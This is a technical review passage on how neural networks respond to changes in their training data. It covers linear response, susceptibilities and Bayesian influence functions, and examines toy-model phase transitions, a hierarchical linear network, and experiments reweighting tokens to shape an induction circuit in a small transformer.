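|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
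| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.001 | 0.0017 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

If the two solutions start with equal weights, linear response predicts that V's share will rise by 2.5 at h = 0.1. The share can't exceed 1, so it can rise by only 0.5, and the prediction is five times too large. If V starts with 0.1% of the weight, linear response predicts a rise of 0.01, but V takes over almost completely, so the prediction is almost a hundred times too small.

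The second error is more dangerous. A developer who gets a prediction of 2.5 for a quantity that can't exceed 1 knows that something is wrong, but a prediction of 0.01 looks like a reason to go ahead. The weights are equal at h = 0.069, and V's share climbs from 10% to 90% over a range of 0.044 in h. A test at h = 0.01 would therefore give no warning of the jump, since the prediction is off by a factor of less than two there.

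The linear range is also shorter in the case with the smaller slope, unlike in the magnet near its critical temperature, where a steep slope went with a short range. A small slope therefore doesn't guarantee a long range. When the two solutions start with equal weights, the prediction stays within 10% of the true value up to h = 0.011. When V starts at 0.1%, it stays that close only up to h = 0.002, because a rare solution's share at first grows exponentially with h.

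The same arithmetic applies to single examples. At β = 1, doubling the weight of one training example shifts the log odds by the difference between the two solutions' losses on that example. If V's loss on it is lower by 2, the odds of V are multiplied by e², or about 7.4. If V started with a 50% share, its share would rise to 88%. The BIF would predict 100%, which is a reasonable estimate, but for tripling the weight it would predict an impossible share of 150%.

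### What a local posterior can and cannot detect

The posterior so far has covered both regions. In a local posterior around a network in U, π_V is effectively zero, so the estimate is just Cov_U. This estimate does not depend on the loss gap Δ or V's starting share, the two numbers that determine when the jump comes.

A susceptibility measured this way therefore doesn't grow large where U and V have equal weight. The trapped Ising simulation of Elliott and Murfet also missed the large covariances of the true equilibrium, which is a mixture of both valleys.

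As in the magnet, a local susceptibility responds only to changes in its own region, for instance when U's valley is about to disappear. So steady, moderate susceptibilities are not evidence that a larger change in the data would be safe.

The strength γ of the Gaussian pull towards the trained network indicates how firmly the method excludes other solutions. Wang and Murfet used γ = 300 for their language model, which lowers the posterior density of a solution at distance 1 by a factor of e^150. A 10% change in the data with Δ = 0.1 shifts the log odds by only 0.3 at the inverse temperature they used. Independently trained networks usually lie much further apart than 1, so the pull usually suppresses them even more.

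Removing the pull would not solve the problem, even if the sampler could move freely between regions. For each estimate in the language model, Wang and Murfet ran 4 chains of 300 draws. If V held 0.1% of the weight, 1,200 independent draws would land in V about once on average, and nearly a third of such runs would miss it. An estimate of Δ from one or two samples would be almost useless. Sampling around U and V separately would be better, but it requires already having an example of each solution.

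This also makes Lee and colleagues' predictions harder to test. They derived the peak from a posterior with weight in two regions, but they measured influence with a local sampler. For a small linear network, they used β = 1,000 and γ = 5,000, which reduces the weight of a solution at distance 1 by a factor of e^2500. Unless the old and new solutions lie very close together, a peak in those measurements probably comes from changes in the shape of one region rather than from the between-region term. Such a peak could still mark a real change in the network, but it would be weaker evidence for the two-region explanation.

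### The inverse temperatures in published experiments

The log odds depend on h only through the product nβ·Δ·h, so the linear range is inversely proportional to nβ. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet sampled at low values, nβ = 30 for the language model and nβ = 100 for the bracket-matching task. The bracket-matching models had 200,000 training examples, so the common choice β = 1/log n would give an nβ of about 16,400, and β = 1 would give 200,000. β = 1 is the value in the free energy formula they use to argue which solution training will favour.

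The table gives the largest h at which the linear prediction stays within 10% of the true value in the two-region model, again with Δ = 0.1. This is also an original calculation.

| nβ | Where the value comes from | From equal weights | From V at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Sampling, language model | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 100 | Sampling, bracket matching | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | The worked example above | 0.011 | 0.002 |
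| 200,000 | Bracket matching at β = 1 | 0.00006 | 0.00001 |

At the sampled temperatures, changes of several percent in the data are within or close to the linear range, so a linear estimate of how the sampled posterior would respond is reasonable. The estimate is much less reliable for predicting which solution a new training run will reach, if one uses the posterior at β = 1 as the guide to training. That posterior is 2,000 times colder than the sampled one in the bracket-matching task, and in the two-region model it would jump in response to almost any practical change in the data.

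The calculation assumes that Δ, the difference between the two solutions' losses on the new data, stays fixed as nβ grows. If both solutions fit the new data perfectly, Δ comes only from the spread of parameters around each one. It then shrinks roughly as 1/(nβ), so nβ·Δ stays about the same and the linear range need not shrink. This is the case for bracket matching, because Wang and Murfet added only examples that both algorithms classify correctly. The last row of the table is therefore too pessimistic for their intervention. It applies to new data on which the solutions disagree, which a developer would often choose in order to favour one of them.

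The low nβ also increases the curvature that the pull adds, γ/(nβ), which is 10 for the language model and 5 for bracket matching. In directions where the loss curves less than that, the sampled response depends mainly on the researchers' choice of γ.

### A toy network that moves between polygons

This matters mainly if separate solutions compete in real networks. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed test of this. It studies an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower layer, with six inputs and two hidden units. Only one input is active at a time, with a random strength between 0 and 1, so the network can store more features than it has hidden units, which researchers call superposition.

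Each input has its own arrow in the plane of the two hidden units, and the solutions are regular polygons. In the pentagon, five arrows point to the corners and the network ignores the sixth input. In the hexagon, all six arrows point to corners. Chen and colleagues proved that such polygons are critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero, and derived local learning coefficients (LLCs) for several of them. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. The LLCs differ by 1.5 because three parameters (the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias) are free in the pentagon but fixed in the hexagon, and each fixed parameter adds 0.5.

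The free energy formula therefore predicts that the posterior will concentrate on the pentagon when there are few examples and on the hexagon when there are many. Its two leading terms put the crossing between about 450 and 1,000 examples, depending on whether the squared error includes the factor of ½ from the probability model. The omitted terms could move it further. A variant of the pentagon with a positive bias on the ignored input has a loss of 0.06180 and the same LLC as the hexagon, 8.5, so on these two terms it should never dominate. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at different numbers of examples and found the main transition that the theory predicts.

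So first-order transitions do occur in the posterior of at least one small network, but this doesn't show that training follows them. In training runs, Chen and colleagues saw long plateaus in the loss followed by sudden drops, each accompanied by a jump in the estimated LLC. They describe the two curves as "opposing staircases". Based on this pattern, they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that every such abrupt change during training has an underlying transition in the posterior.

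The staircases fit the hypothesis, but another account predicts much the same pattern without any posterior. Chen and colleagues themselves review a large literature on linear networks in which gradient descent moves from one saddle point (a critical point with a downhill way out) to the next, with loss falling and complexity rising at each step. Even if the hypothesis is right and each jump in training has a posterior transition behind it, there could still be posterior transitions that training never makes, for instance because a barrier separates the two regions.

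The more serious gap for linear response is that these experiments varied the number of examples but not the data distribution. Chen and colleagues mention jumps caused by a change in the data distribution as another important class, but do not study them.

### A transformer that generalises first and memorises later

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) came closer to the case of changing data, and used a larger network, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters to do regression from examples in their input. Each sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights, called the task, are the same throughout a sequence, and the network has to infer them from the earlier pairs to predict the next y.

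The tasks come from a fixed list of M tasks. Carroll and colleagues varied M from 1 to 32,768 and added a case in which every sequence has a new task. A network can solve the problem in two ways.

Ridge regression fits the weights to the pairs seen so far by least squares, with a penalty on large weights. It ignores the list and works on any task. The other method, called dMMSE, requires memorising the list. It averages the M tasks, giving much more weight to those that fit the pairs seen so far. For any finite M, dMMSE has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, but it does badly on tasks that are not on the list. As M grows, the two methods' predictions on the training distribution become more similar, and the advantage of memorising shrinks.

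Networks trained on few tasks ended up close to dMMSE, and those trained on many ended up close to ridge regression. At intermediate M, the networks first moved towards ridge regression, then away from it as they memorised the list, so their loss on new tasks fell and then rose. Panwar and colleagues noticed this rise in 2024, and Carroll and colleagues call the phenomenon transient ridge.

To follow the change without assuming the two methods in advance, Carroll and colleagues recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences at every checkpoint and extracted the main directions of variation. The second direction corresponded to the difference between ridge regression and dMMSE. In a plot of the first two directions, the paths of networks at intermediate M bend towards ridge regression before they reach dMMSE, and the bend grows as M approaches the value above which networks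 no longer memorise. These two directions account for only 27.5% of the variation.

Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between loss and complexity in the free energy. Ridge regression has a higher loss but is simpler, so it has the lower free energy early on, and memorising has the lower free energy once its lower loss counts for more. They estimated the LLC of the competing solutions to test this, and report that the estimates support it. They also cite rival explanations of similar behaviour in a related classification task. Nguyen and Reddy propose that the network learns from context faster than it memorises, and Chan and colleagues propose that learning from context is at first the more accurate method for rare classes. Neither explanation relies on a posterior. The LLC estimates are evidence that complexity has a role, but the explanation uses training time as a stand-in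 for the number of examples in a posterior, and the two are not the same.

The dependence on M is the result of this experiment most relevant to the linear range. Each list contains all the shorter ones, so doubling M amounts to replacing half of the training distribution with sequences from new tasks, which is a mixture with h = 0.5. A network that has memorised the old list does worse on the new tasks than ridge regression does, so Δ favours ridge regression, and at some M the outcome of training changes from memorisation to ridge regression. The data therefore decide between two solutions in a network of realistic design, although Carroll and colleagues did not measure susceptibilities or try small values of h.

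The new data also create a third solution, which memorises the longer list and was not a good fit before. A calculation with only the two original regions would omit this solution and overstate the advantage of ridge regression.

The calculation also assumes a barrier between the two solutions, which was probably absent for the networks at intermediate M. A posterior can shift its weight between regions that no downhill path connects, but gradient descent can move between them only through the noise in its steps. Since these networks left ridge regression during ordinary training, a downhill path probably led away from it. A local posterior around such a checkpoint might then include the start of the path to the next solution, which it could not do if a barrier separated the two.

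## A linear network learning a hierarchy of categories

Lee and colleagues tested their predictions about how influence changes during training on a network simple enough for a formula to describe its whole course of learning. The task comes from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), which set out to explain why children learn broad categories before fine ones.

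Lee and colleagues used a version with eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network receives only an item's identity, encoded as seven 0s and a single 1, so the input doesn't show that a dog is more like a cat than like a pine. The network has to predict the item's 15 features, and close relatives share more features than distant ones. It multiplies the input by one weight matrix to get the activity of 50 hidden units, then multiplies that by a second matrix to get the predicted features. It starts from very small random weights and trains for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data).

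### One distinction at a time

Saxe and colleagues apply the singular value decomposition to the table of items and features. Each mode pairs a distinction between items, such as animals versus plants, with the features that go with it. Its singular value s measures how much of the table it accounts for. During training, the network's own version of the mode grows from a tiny initial strength g₀ to the full value s:

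g(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/g₀)

where τ sets the time scale. This is an S-shaped curve. The time to learn a mode is roughly (τ/s)·ln(s/g₀), so the network learns strong modes first. In hierarchical data, the broader distinctions have larger singular values, and the network therefore separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. With small initial weights, the steep part of each curve is short compared with the wait before it, and the loss falls in steps.

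This order produces temporary errors. In a related example from Saxe and colleagues, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly first rises and then falls, because the network learns that salmon and canaries are both animals before it learns to tell fish from birds. Saxe and colleagues prove that a network without a hidden layer never makes this kind of error.

### Why "dog" helps "sparrow" and then harms it

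Lee and colleagues derive the influence of one item on another from the same growth formula. Giving the dog extra weight changes the table slightly, which changes each mode's singular value and rotates the modes a little. They put the new singular values into the formula to find how the network's predictions at time t would change, then multiply that change by the sparrow's remaining error to get the change in the sparrow's loss. The result depends on the strength g(t) of every mode, so influence changes as the network learns.

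The reason for the sign is easier to see if we ask a simpler question: if the network takes one extra gradient step on the dog, what happens to the sparrow's loss? For two different items in this network, the reduction in loss per unit of step size is exactly

(overlap of their hidden activities) × (overlap of their remaining errors)

where an overlap is an inner product, positive if the two lists of numbers point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. The first factor is there because the items share the second matrix, and a change that the dog makes to it affects the sparrow only if the two activate similar hidden units. The second factor measures whether the two items need the same correction.

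Suppose that each group in the family tree has one feature, shared by all its members. A tree with eight items has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 groups, including the single items, which matches the number of features in the experiment. The table shows how one extra step on the dog affects the other item's loss, with positive numbers for reductions. These numbers come from an original, unpublished calculation.

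| What the network has learned so far | Effect on cat | Effect on sparrow | Effect on pine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all living things share | 0.54 | 0.06 | −0.42 |
| Also animals versus plants | 0.20 | −0.61 | 0 |
| Also mammals versus birds | −0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| Also dogs versus cats | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first the network has not learned the features that animals share, so training on either the dog or the sparrow reduces its error on the other. Once it has learned those features, it still gives both animals nearly the same hidden activity, but their remaining errors point in opposite directions. An extra step on the dog then increases the error on the sparrow, because the network predicts more mammal features for every animal. This stops when the network can distinguish mammals from birds. The effect of training on the dog reverses in the same way for the cat, one stage later.

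Lee and colleagues report this pattern, in which the dog helps the sparrow early on and harms it while the network is learning to separate mammals from birds. They also find that influence peaks when the hidden activities of two groups branch apart. In the tree above, with every mode starting at a strength of 0.0001, the harm to the sparrow is greatest when the network has learned about a tenth of the mammals-versus-birds mode, so the peak comes closer to the start of the transition than to its middle.

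### Three measurements and a retraining experiment

Lee and colleagues compared three ways of tracking the dog's influence through training. Two were the analytic formula and the local BIF, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. The third was leave-one-out retraining, in which they retrained the network without the dog and compared the other items' losses at each epoch. By all three measures, the influence rises and falls during training and changes sign.

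The agreement is good evidence, but the way the sampler settings were chosen weakens it slightly. Lee and colleagues tried many settings and plotted the BIF with the ones that gave the best correlation with leave-one-out retraining. Nobody could tune the sampler this way on a large model, because doing so requires the retraining that the BIF is meant to avoid. But the correlation changed smoothly with the settings, so the result does not depend on one lucky choice.

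The analytic formula also describes a slightly different change from the other two. It increases the dog's entry in the table of items and features, but not the frequency of its input. By the end of training, this change would make the network exaggerate the dog's features, whereas a network that sees the dog more often would still learn the correct ones. This probably affects the sizes of the predicted influences more than their pattern, since in either case the sparrow's loss stops responding once the sparrow's error is gone.

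To test whether timing matters, Lee and colleagues also removed the dog for only 100 epochs, starting at a different point in each run, and added up the change in another item's loss over those epochs. Removing the dog raised the cat's loss most at around epoch 3,000 and lowered it most at around epoch 6,000, close to the times when the dog's measured influence was most helpful and most harmful. The critical window for the sparrow came earlier, as expected from the hierarchy.

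The dog changes how the network learns the sparrow but not the final error on it, which is zero either way because each item has its own input and the network can fit all eight perfectly. An influence measured at the end of training would correctly be close to zero, but it would not show that the dog had first sped up the learning of the sparrow and then slowed it down. Lee and colleagues therefore argue for stagewise data attribution, which measures influence separately at each stage instead of giving each example one score. They point out that help and harm could cancel in methods that add up an example's contributions over the whole run. *Capturing the temporal dependence of training data influence* (2025), which uses a different method, also finds distinct phases, with data from the early and late stages affecting the final model most.

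### Saddle points instead of two valleys

Lee and colleagues predicted sign changes and peaks from a posterior that divides its probability between two regions. This network's loss has no second valley for the probability to move to. As Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) note in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, every minimum of a linear network with one hidden layer is a global minimum, and every saddle point has a direction in which the loss curves downwards. They conjecture that training from very small weights passes near a series of saddles, each with more modes than the last, and they prove this for the first step. The plateaus in the hierarchy experiment occur when training passes near such saddles.

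Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) show in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* what kind of transition such a network can have. They add a penalty of strength b on large weights and ask which modes survive at the minimum. In the simplest case with one hidden layer, the loss for a mode with singular value s and weight σ in each layer is, up to a constant,

σ⁴ − 2(s − b)σ²

This has the same form as the free energy of a magnet near its critical temperature. If b is larger than s, the minimum is at σ = 0 and the network does not learn the mode. Once b falls below s, the mode's strength σ² grows continuously from zero, in proportion to s − b. With two or more hidden layers, the minimum at zero remains alongside a second one, and the network can jump between them. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) had already proved that one hidden layer gives a continuous transition and more layers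 give a first-order one.

So the closest analogue for the hierarchy network is the magnet's continuous transition, where linear response can also fail. If b is 0.55 and s is 0.50, the mode is absent, and a very small change in the data has no effect on it. Linear response therefore predicts that a larger change will have no effect either, but changing the data enough to raise s to 0.60 makes the mode appear with a strength of 0.05.

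Ladewig and colleagues studied the minima of the loss without noise, so their result doesn't rule out a posterior that puts some weight near a saddle and some near the global minimum when there are few examples. But with a pull as strong as γ = 5,000, the sampler in the hierarchy experiment could hardly have detected such a split. The pull has to be strong because the loss pushes samples away from a saddle in the downhill directions. In the tree above, the steepest downward curvature of the summed loss is about 3.9, at the start of training, which becomes a push of about 3,900 at β = 1,000. A pull of 5,000 is just strong enough to hold the samples everywhere. With a much weaker pull, they would slide towards the next solution, which is probably part of the reason Lee and colleagues found that strong pulls gave the best match with retraining.

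What, then, does the BIF measure at these checkpoints? In a small cloud, each item's loss is nearly linear in the parameters. If the pull dominates, the cloud has a variance of about 1/γ in every direction, and the covariance of two items' losses is about

(gradient of one loss) · (gradient of the other) / γ

The table above gives that inner product for the dog and the sparrow. The data also narrow the cloud in steep directions, so the approximation is more accurate for signs than for sizes. But the approximation explains both the reversal and the peak with a single cloud that stays in one place.

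The three measurements agree, which shows that a local covariance can give the right sign and timing for an example's effect on training, even at a checkpoint far from any minimum, where the theory does not guarantee this. The experiment does not confirm the two-region explanation, because one region is enough to produce all the results. That explanation may still be right for deeper networks with separate minima.

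### Delimiters and repeated patterns in language models

Lee and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in Pythia, a public family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They mainly used the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and measured the BIF between individual tokens. They sorted tokens into classes by their role in the text: parts of words, word endings, formatting, left delimiters such as opening brackets, right delimiters, and induction patterns. A token belongs to an induction pattern if the same pair of tokens occurred earlier in the text, so that a model could predict the second token by copying. They averaged the influence between classes, leaving out pairs of identical tokens.

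They divided each covariance by the product of the two losses' standard deviations, which turns it into a correlation and makes it more stable between checkpoints. The curves therefore show the direction and timing of the changes, but not how much any loss would change.

Left and right delimiters help each other very early in training, but they soon begin to harm each other, and the harm grows as the model learns to tell them apart. The explanation for the dog and the sparrow fits here too. A model that has only learned where brackets tend to occur benefits from any bracket, but once it has to choose between opening and closing ones, the two need opposite corrections. However, the average over a class can hide influences of both signs. Later in training, opening and closing brackets of the same type come to help each other if they are curly, square or angle brackets, but not if they are parentheses.

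For induction patterns, the influence between tokens begins to change as early as step 128, strengthens over the next 30,000 steps, and then declines. Lee and colleagues note that this matches earlier work on Pythia, which found that the circuit for continuing repeated sequences begins to form at about that time and is strongest around 30,000 steps.

The public checkpoints were too far apart to follow the critical period, so they trained a 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They measured influence on artificial sequences whose second half repeats a random first half. No two sequences shared a token, so the only thing the repeated halves had in common was that a model could predict them by copying. The correlation between the losses on the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off, while the correlation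 for the random halves showed no such change. The attention heads that do the copying began copying just before the correlation rose, so in this run the BIF detected the transition as it happened but gave no advance warning.

### The same intervention at different times

In their last experiment, Lee and colleagues changed the data during training. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps and, in separate runs, multiplied the weight of induction tokens by 4 for 500 steps. All runs had the same initial parameters and data order, so they differed only in when the extra weight was applied.

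| Window with extra weight | Effect on the copying heads |
|---|---|
| Before about step 2,000 | They form late, or not stably at all |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Similar to normal training, but their copying scores stay high for longer |
| Steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Their copying scores rise rapidly during the window |

Without intervention, the heads form at around step 7,000. The late windows brought this forward to as early as step 5,000, but the early windows did harm, even though they added weight to the examples that the heads learn to predict. The BIF in the run without intervention was consistent with this. It was higher in the early period, which Lee and colleagues interpret as interference between the tokens, and fell rapidly at about the time the extra weight began to help.

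That interpretation could be more precise. Lee and colleagues meant to predict the effect from the level of the BIF, with more negative values meaning more help, but they explain several of the results by how fast it was falling. The two can give different predictions, since the BIF could be strongly negative and no longer changing. The comparison also uses only one set of initial weights, so we don't know how much the critical window moves from run to run. And a factor of 4 is a large change to predict from a derivative. Still, the reversal is large and occurred in a real training run with ordinary text.

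A susceptibility measured at one checkpoint can therefore be correct there and have the wrong sign a stage later, as with the dog and the sparrow. Taking more samples at the first checkpoint or making a smaller change to the data would not correct the prediction for the second, because the slope has changed sign between them.

A developer who plans to change the data partway through a run should measure the susceptibility near the point where the change will take effect. The effect of changing the data for a whole new run is harder to predict, because the change acts at every stage, including those where it does harm. In the 3-million-parameter transformer, a measurement at step 5,000 would have given a developer good reason to add induction patterns, but adding them from the first step could have delayed the circuit they were meant to strengthen.

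## The induction circuit in a small transformer

Lee and colleagues changed the weight of induction patterns for only 500 steps at a time, so they did not show the effect of a change that lasts a whole training run. Wang and Murfet tested this on the induction circuit, the group of attention heads that continues repeated sequences, and used the tokens' susceptibilities to choose which ones to reweight.

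### How the circuit continues a repeated word

A tokeniser with a small vocabulary splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". The first time the name appears in a story, a model has little basis for predicting "urs" after "D". The second time, it can look up the token that followed "D" before. A two-layer transformer does this in three steps.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the first "urs" attends to the token before it and leaves a record there that "D" came just before.
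2. In the second layer, an induction head at the new "D" searches the earlier text for a position with that record, and finds "urs".
3. The induction head copies "urs" into the prediction for the next token.

The second step uses the output of the first, so the two kinds of head are useful only together. Researchers call a repeat of this kind an induction pattern if the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in ordinary text. This limit excludes common pairs, which a model can predict without using the earlier occurrence.

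The network in these experiments has 3,355,016 parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, without the other processing layers that transformers usually have. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. Heads are labelled by layer and number, counting from zero, so 1:6 is a head in the second layer. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads, and 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads. Head 0:5, which attends to the current token, is also part of the circuit. Networks that start from other random weights build the same circuit from different heads, and some have one induction head instead of two.

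### When the circuit forms

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout training and divided the run into stages wherever the curve levelled off. They checked what the network was learning in each stage only after making these divisions.

| Stage | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The network learns which token tends to follow the current one |
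| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use their positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and predictions late in a text improve relative to early ones |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No major change found |

The first four stages appeared in all five runs they compared. They detected induction heads with the prefix-matching score, which measures how strongly a head at the second occurrence of a token attends to that token's first occurrence. They computed the score on random sequences, where no other cue could help.

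By this score, most of the change happens in LM4, but the future previous-token and induction heads begin to read and write the same internal signals during LM2, thousands of steps before their attention patterns change. The apparently abrupt transition therefore follows a long, gradual preparation. It also does not fit the simple account from the free energy formula, in which the posterior moves to a solution with a lower loss and a higher LLC, because the LLC falls during LM3. Hoogland and colleagues say that current theories of how networks develop do not explain such decreases.

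### The circuit in the response matrix

Baker and colleagues measured the susceptibility of every head to 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. They then computed the principal components, or main directions of variation, separately for each layer. The first component is nearly the same for all heads and mostly separates the beginnings of words from their endings. It accounts for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second.

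The second component (PC2) accounts for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it picks out the circuit, with positive loadings on exactly the five heads listed above and negative loadings on the other eleven. If the signs were random, a split that matched the circuit in both layers would occur about once in 16,000 tries. On the data side, PC2 contrasts induction patterns with word endings. The same pairing appeared in all four networks, although the heads differed. This is good evidence that susceptibilities can be used to find real structure without specifying it in advance.

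As Wang and Murfet point out, every head ends up with a positive raw susceptibility to induction patterns, which would count as suppression. The circuit's heads differ from the others in magnitude, not in sign. The usual description, that the circuit "expresses" induction patterns and the other heads "suppress" them, therefore holds only relative to the average head.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same measurements through training. They combined the heads of both layers into one matrix and plotted the tokens with UMAP, which reduces many dimensions to two or three and tries to keep neighbours together. The tokens form a long, thin body, with PC2 running across its width. As the circuit forms, the body thickens, with induction patterns on one side and word endings on the other. UMAP can distort distances, so the variance is better evidence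 than the plot. Among induction tokens, PC2's share of the variance rose from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500.

The average susceptibility to induction patterns is small and negative until about step 2,000. It then rises slowly until shortly before step 10,000, when it rises fast, and it is positive by the end of training. A developer who measured it at step 1,000 would therefore have predicted a response of the opposite sign from one who measured it on the finished network, much as with the dog and the sparrow in the linear network.

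### Retraining with different token weights

Wang and Murfet wanted to strengthen or weaken the induction circuit. When the target is a single mode of the response matrix, the patterning equation reduces to shifting the data along the pattern paired with that mode. Here that means reweighting tokens according to their PC2 values, which are strongly negative for induction patterns.

Using the original, fully trained network, they computed a susceptibility for each of its 16 heads on every token in about 4,000 steps' worth of training data. This took roughly 500 times as much computation as training the network. They then projected each token's 16 susceptibilities onto PC2 and used the result to set the weight on that token's loss. Tokens with a value below −2 got the weight being tested (0, 1, 2 or 4), and tokens above 0 kept a weight of 1. Between −2 and 0, the weight changed gradually from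 one to the other.

They trained four networks from scratch with each setting, for up to about 20,000 steps. They had scored only enough data for 4,000 steps, so the networks went through it about five times. The networks with weight 1 also repeated the data, so the comparison between settings is still fair.

| Weight | Susceptibility to induction patterns at the end | Variance along PC2 (one network each) | Induction heads |
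|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About a tenth of normal | 0.98% | Almost none |
| 1 | Normal | 2.96% | Usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | Normal or slightly higher | 2.88% | Form earlier, with higher prefix-matching scores |
| 4 | Normal or slightly higher | 2.16% | Form earlier, with higher scores; often three |

Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. So extra weight over a whole run made the circuit form earlier, even though Lee and colleagues had found that extra weight in the first 2,000 steps alone delays it. Most likely, the speedup in later stages outweighed the early delay. Some of the difference could also come from how the two experiments chose their tokens. Lee and colleagues used the definition of an induction pattern, while Wang and Murfet used PC2.

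The intervention was not perfectly targeted, since weight 0 also somewhat changed the susceptibilities to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Some of this is unsurprising, because a repeated number can count as both a number and an induction pattern, and PC2 was never a pure measure of induction. With weights 2 and 4, the susceptibilities to the other patterns stayed close to normal. In one network per setting, the loss on the original data was lowest with weight 1 and highest with weight 0, so strengthening the circuit also increased the loss.

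It is unclear how much the susceptibilities contributed to this result. Anyone who knew what induction heads do would expect fewer of them after removing the text they learn from. All the settings used the same PC2 scores, and none reweighted an equal number of random tokens for comparison. Wang and Murfet also got predictable changes with a simpler method, editing the training text by hand after looking at the UMAP plot of the susceptibilities. *Embryology* had found a separate cluster of tokens that follow long runs of spaces. When Wang and Murfet cut those runs from the training data, the cluster lost its shape, and when they added long runs of closing curly brackets, a similar cluster appeared for brackets. The induction experiment adds a way to choose tokens directly from their PC2 values, without defining an induction pattern. This would matter more for a structure that nobody understands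 yet.

### Is the response proportional?

The susceptibility to induction patterns doesn't appear to change in proportion to the perturbation. Suppose the reweighted tokens make up 5% of the text. Removing them (weight 0) is then a perturbation of about h = −0.05, while weights 2 and 4 give about +0.05 and +0.13. If removing them lowers the susceptibility by 90%, a proportional response would raise it by about 80% at weight 2 and 220% at weight 4. Wang and Murfet describe the actual values as slightly higher than normal in one place and similar to normal in another.

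The variance along PC2 does not rise with the weight. The order of the last three values probably means little, because the original network, which also had normal weights, had a value of 2.24%. Ordinary differences between runs could produce the whole spread among these values, but the value for weight 0 is well outside that range.

However, this is an imperfect test of linear response. A susceptibility is a slope, so if a head's average excess loss responded exactly linearly to the data, its susceptibility would be the same at every weight. The near-constant values from 1 to 4 are therefore consistent with linear response for that quantity, but the tenfold drop at weight 0 is evidence against it. This comparison is rough because it uses separately trained networks and measures all of them on the original data. The prefix-matching score is an even less direct test, because the equation predicts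 changes in average excess loss, and concluding from those changes that the circuit gets stronger depends on how PC2 is interpreted.

The experiment also did not test a predicted size. Wang and Murfet set the target as a direction, without specifying how far to move along it, and chose the weights 0, 2 and 4 themselves. They also changed only the induction side of PC2 and left the word endings alone. The experiment supports a prediction about direction, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have used a susceptibility to calculate how much weight to use.

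The linear network of the previous section shows why a circuit might respond in this lopsided way. The following calculation is original and unpublished. Give all the data behind one mode a weight k, and the mode's strength g grows according to

τ · dg/dt = 2k · g · (s − g)

The weight k multiplies the speed of learning by k but doesn't change the final strength, which is s for any positive k. If the mode takes 8,000 steps to learn at k = 1, it takes 8,000/k steps at weight k. Linear response from k = 1 predicts 8,000 · (2 − k) steps instead.

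| Weight k | Steps to learn the mode | Linear response prediction | Final strength | Linear response prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 16,000 | 0 | s |
| 0.9 | 8,900 | 8,800 | s | s |
| 1.1 | 7,300 | 7,200 | s | s |
| 2 | 4,000 | 0 | s | s |
| 4 | 2,000 | −16,000 | s | s |

The predicted learning time is within 10% of the true value only for weights between about 0.7 and 1.3, and all three changed weights in the experiment are far outside that range. The predicted final strength is exact at every positive weight but completely wrong at zero.

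This matches the broad pattern in the transformer, where removal had a drastic effect and extra weight mostly changed the timing. It doesn't explain the additional heads or the higher prefix-matching scores at weight 4, because a single mode with a fixed final strength can produce neither. The transformer's optimiser also rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients, so extra weight should speed up learning by less than the formula implies.

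The formula also makes it uncertain whether weight 0 prevented the circuit or only delayed it. Tokens with a PC2 value between −2 and 0 kept part of their weight, so some induction patterns probably stayed in the data. A mode with a tenth of its normal weight would need 80,000 steps, and would look absent at 20,000. Wang and Murfet write of "delaying or preventing" the circuit, and runs of this length can't always show which occurred.

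The four settings tested leave a gap where the outcome changes most. Weights such as 0.9 and 1.1 would test the linear range directly, and weights between 0 and 1 would show whether the circuit fades out gradually or disappears at a threshold.

### Weights from a finished network

The recipe assumes that a response measured at one checkpoint applies at another, even one much earlier in training. The susceptibilities came from a network with a finished circuit, but Wang and Murfet applied the weights to new runs from the first step, when the average susceptibility to induction patterns still has the opposite sign.

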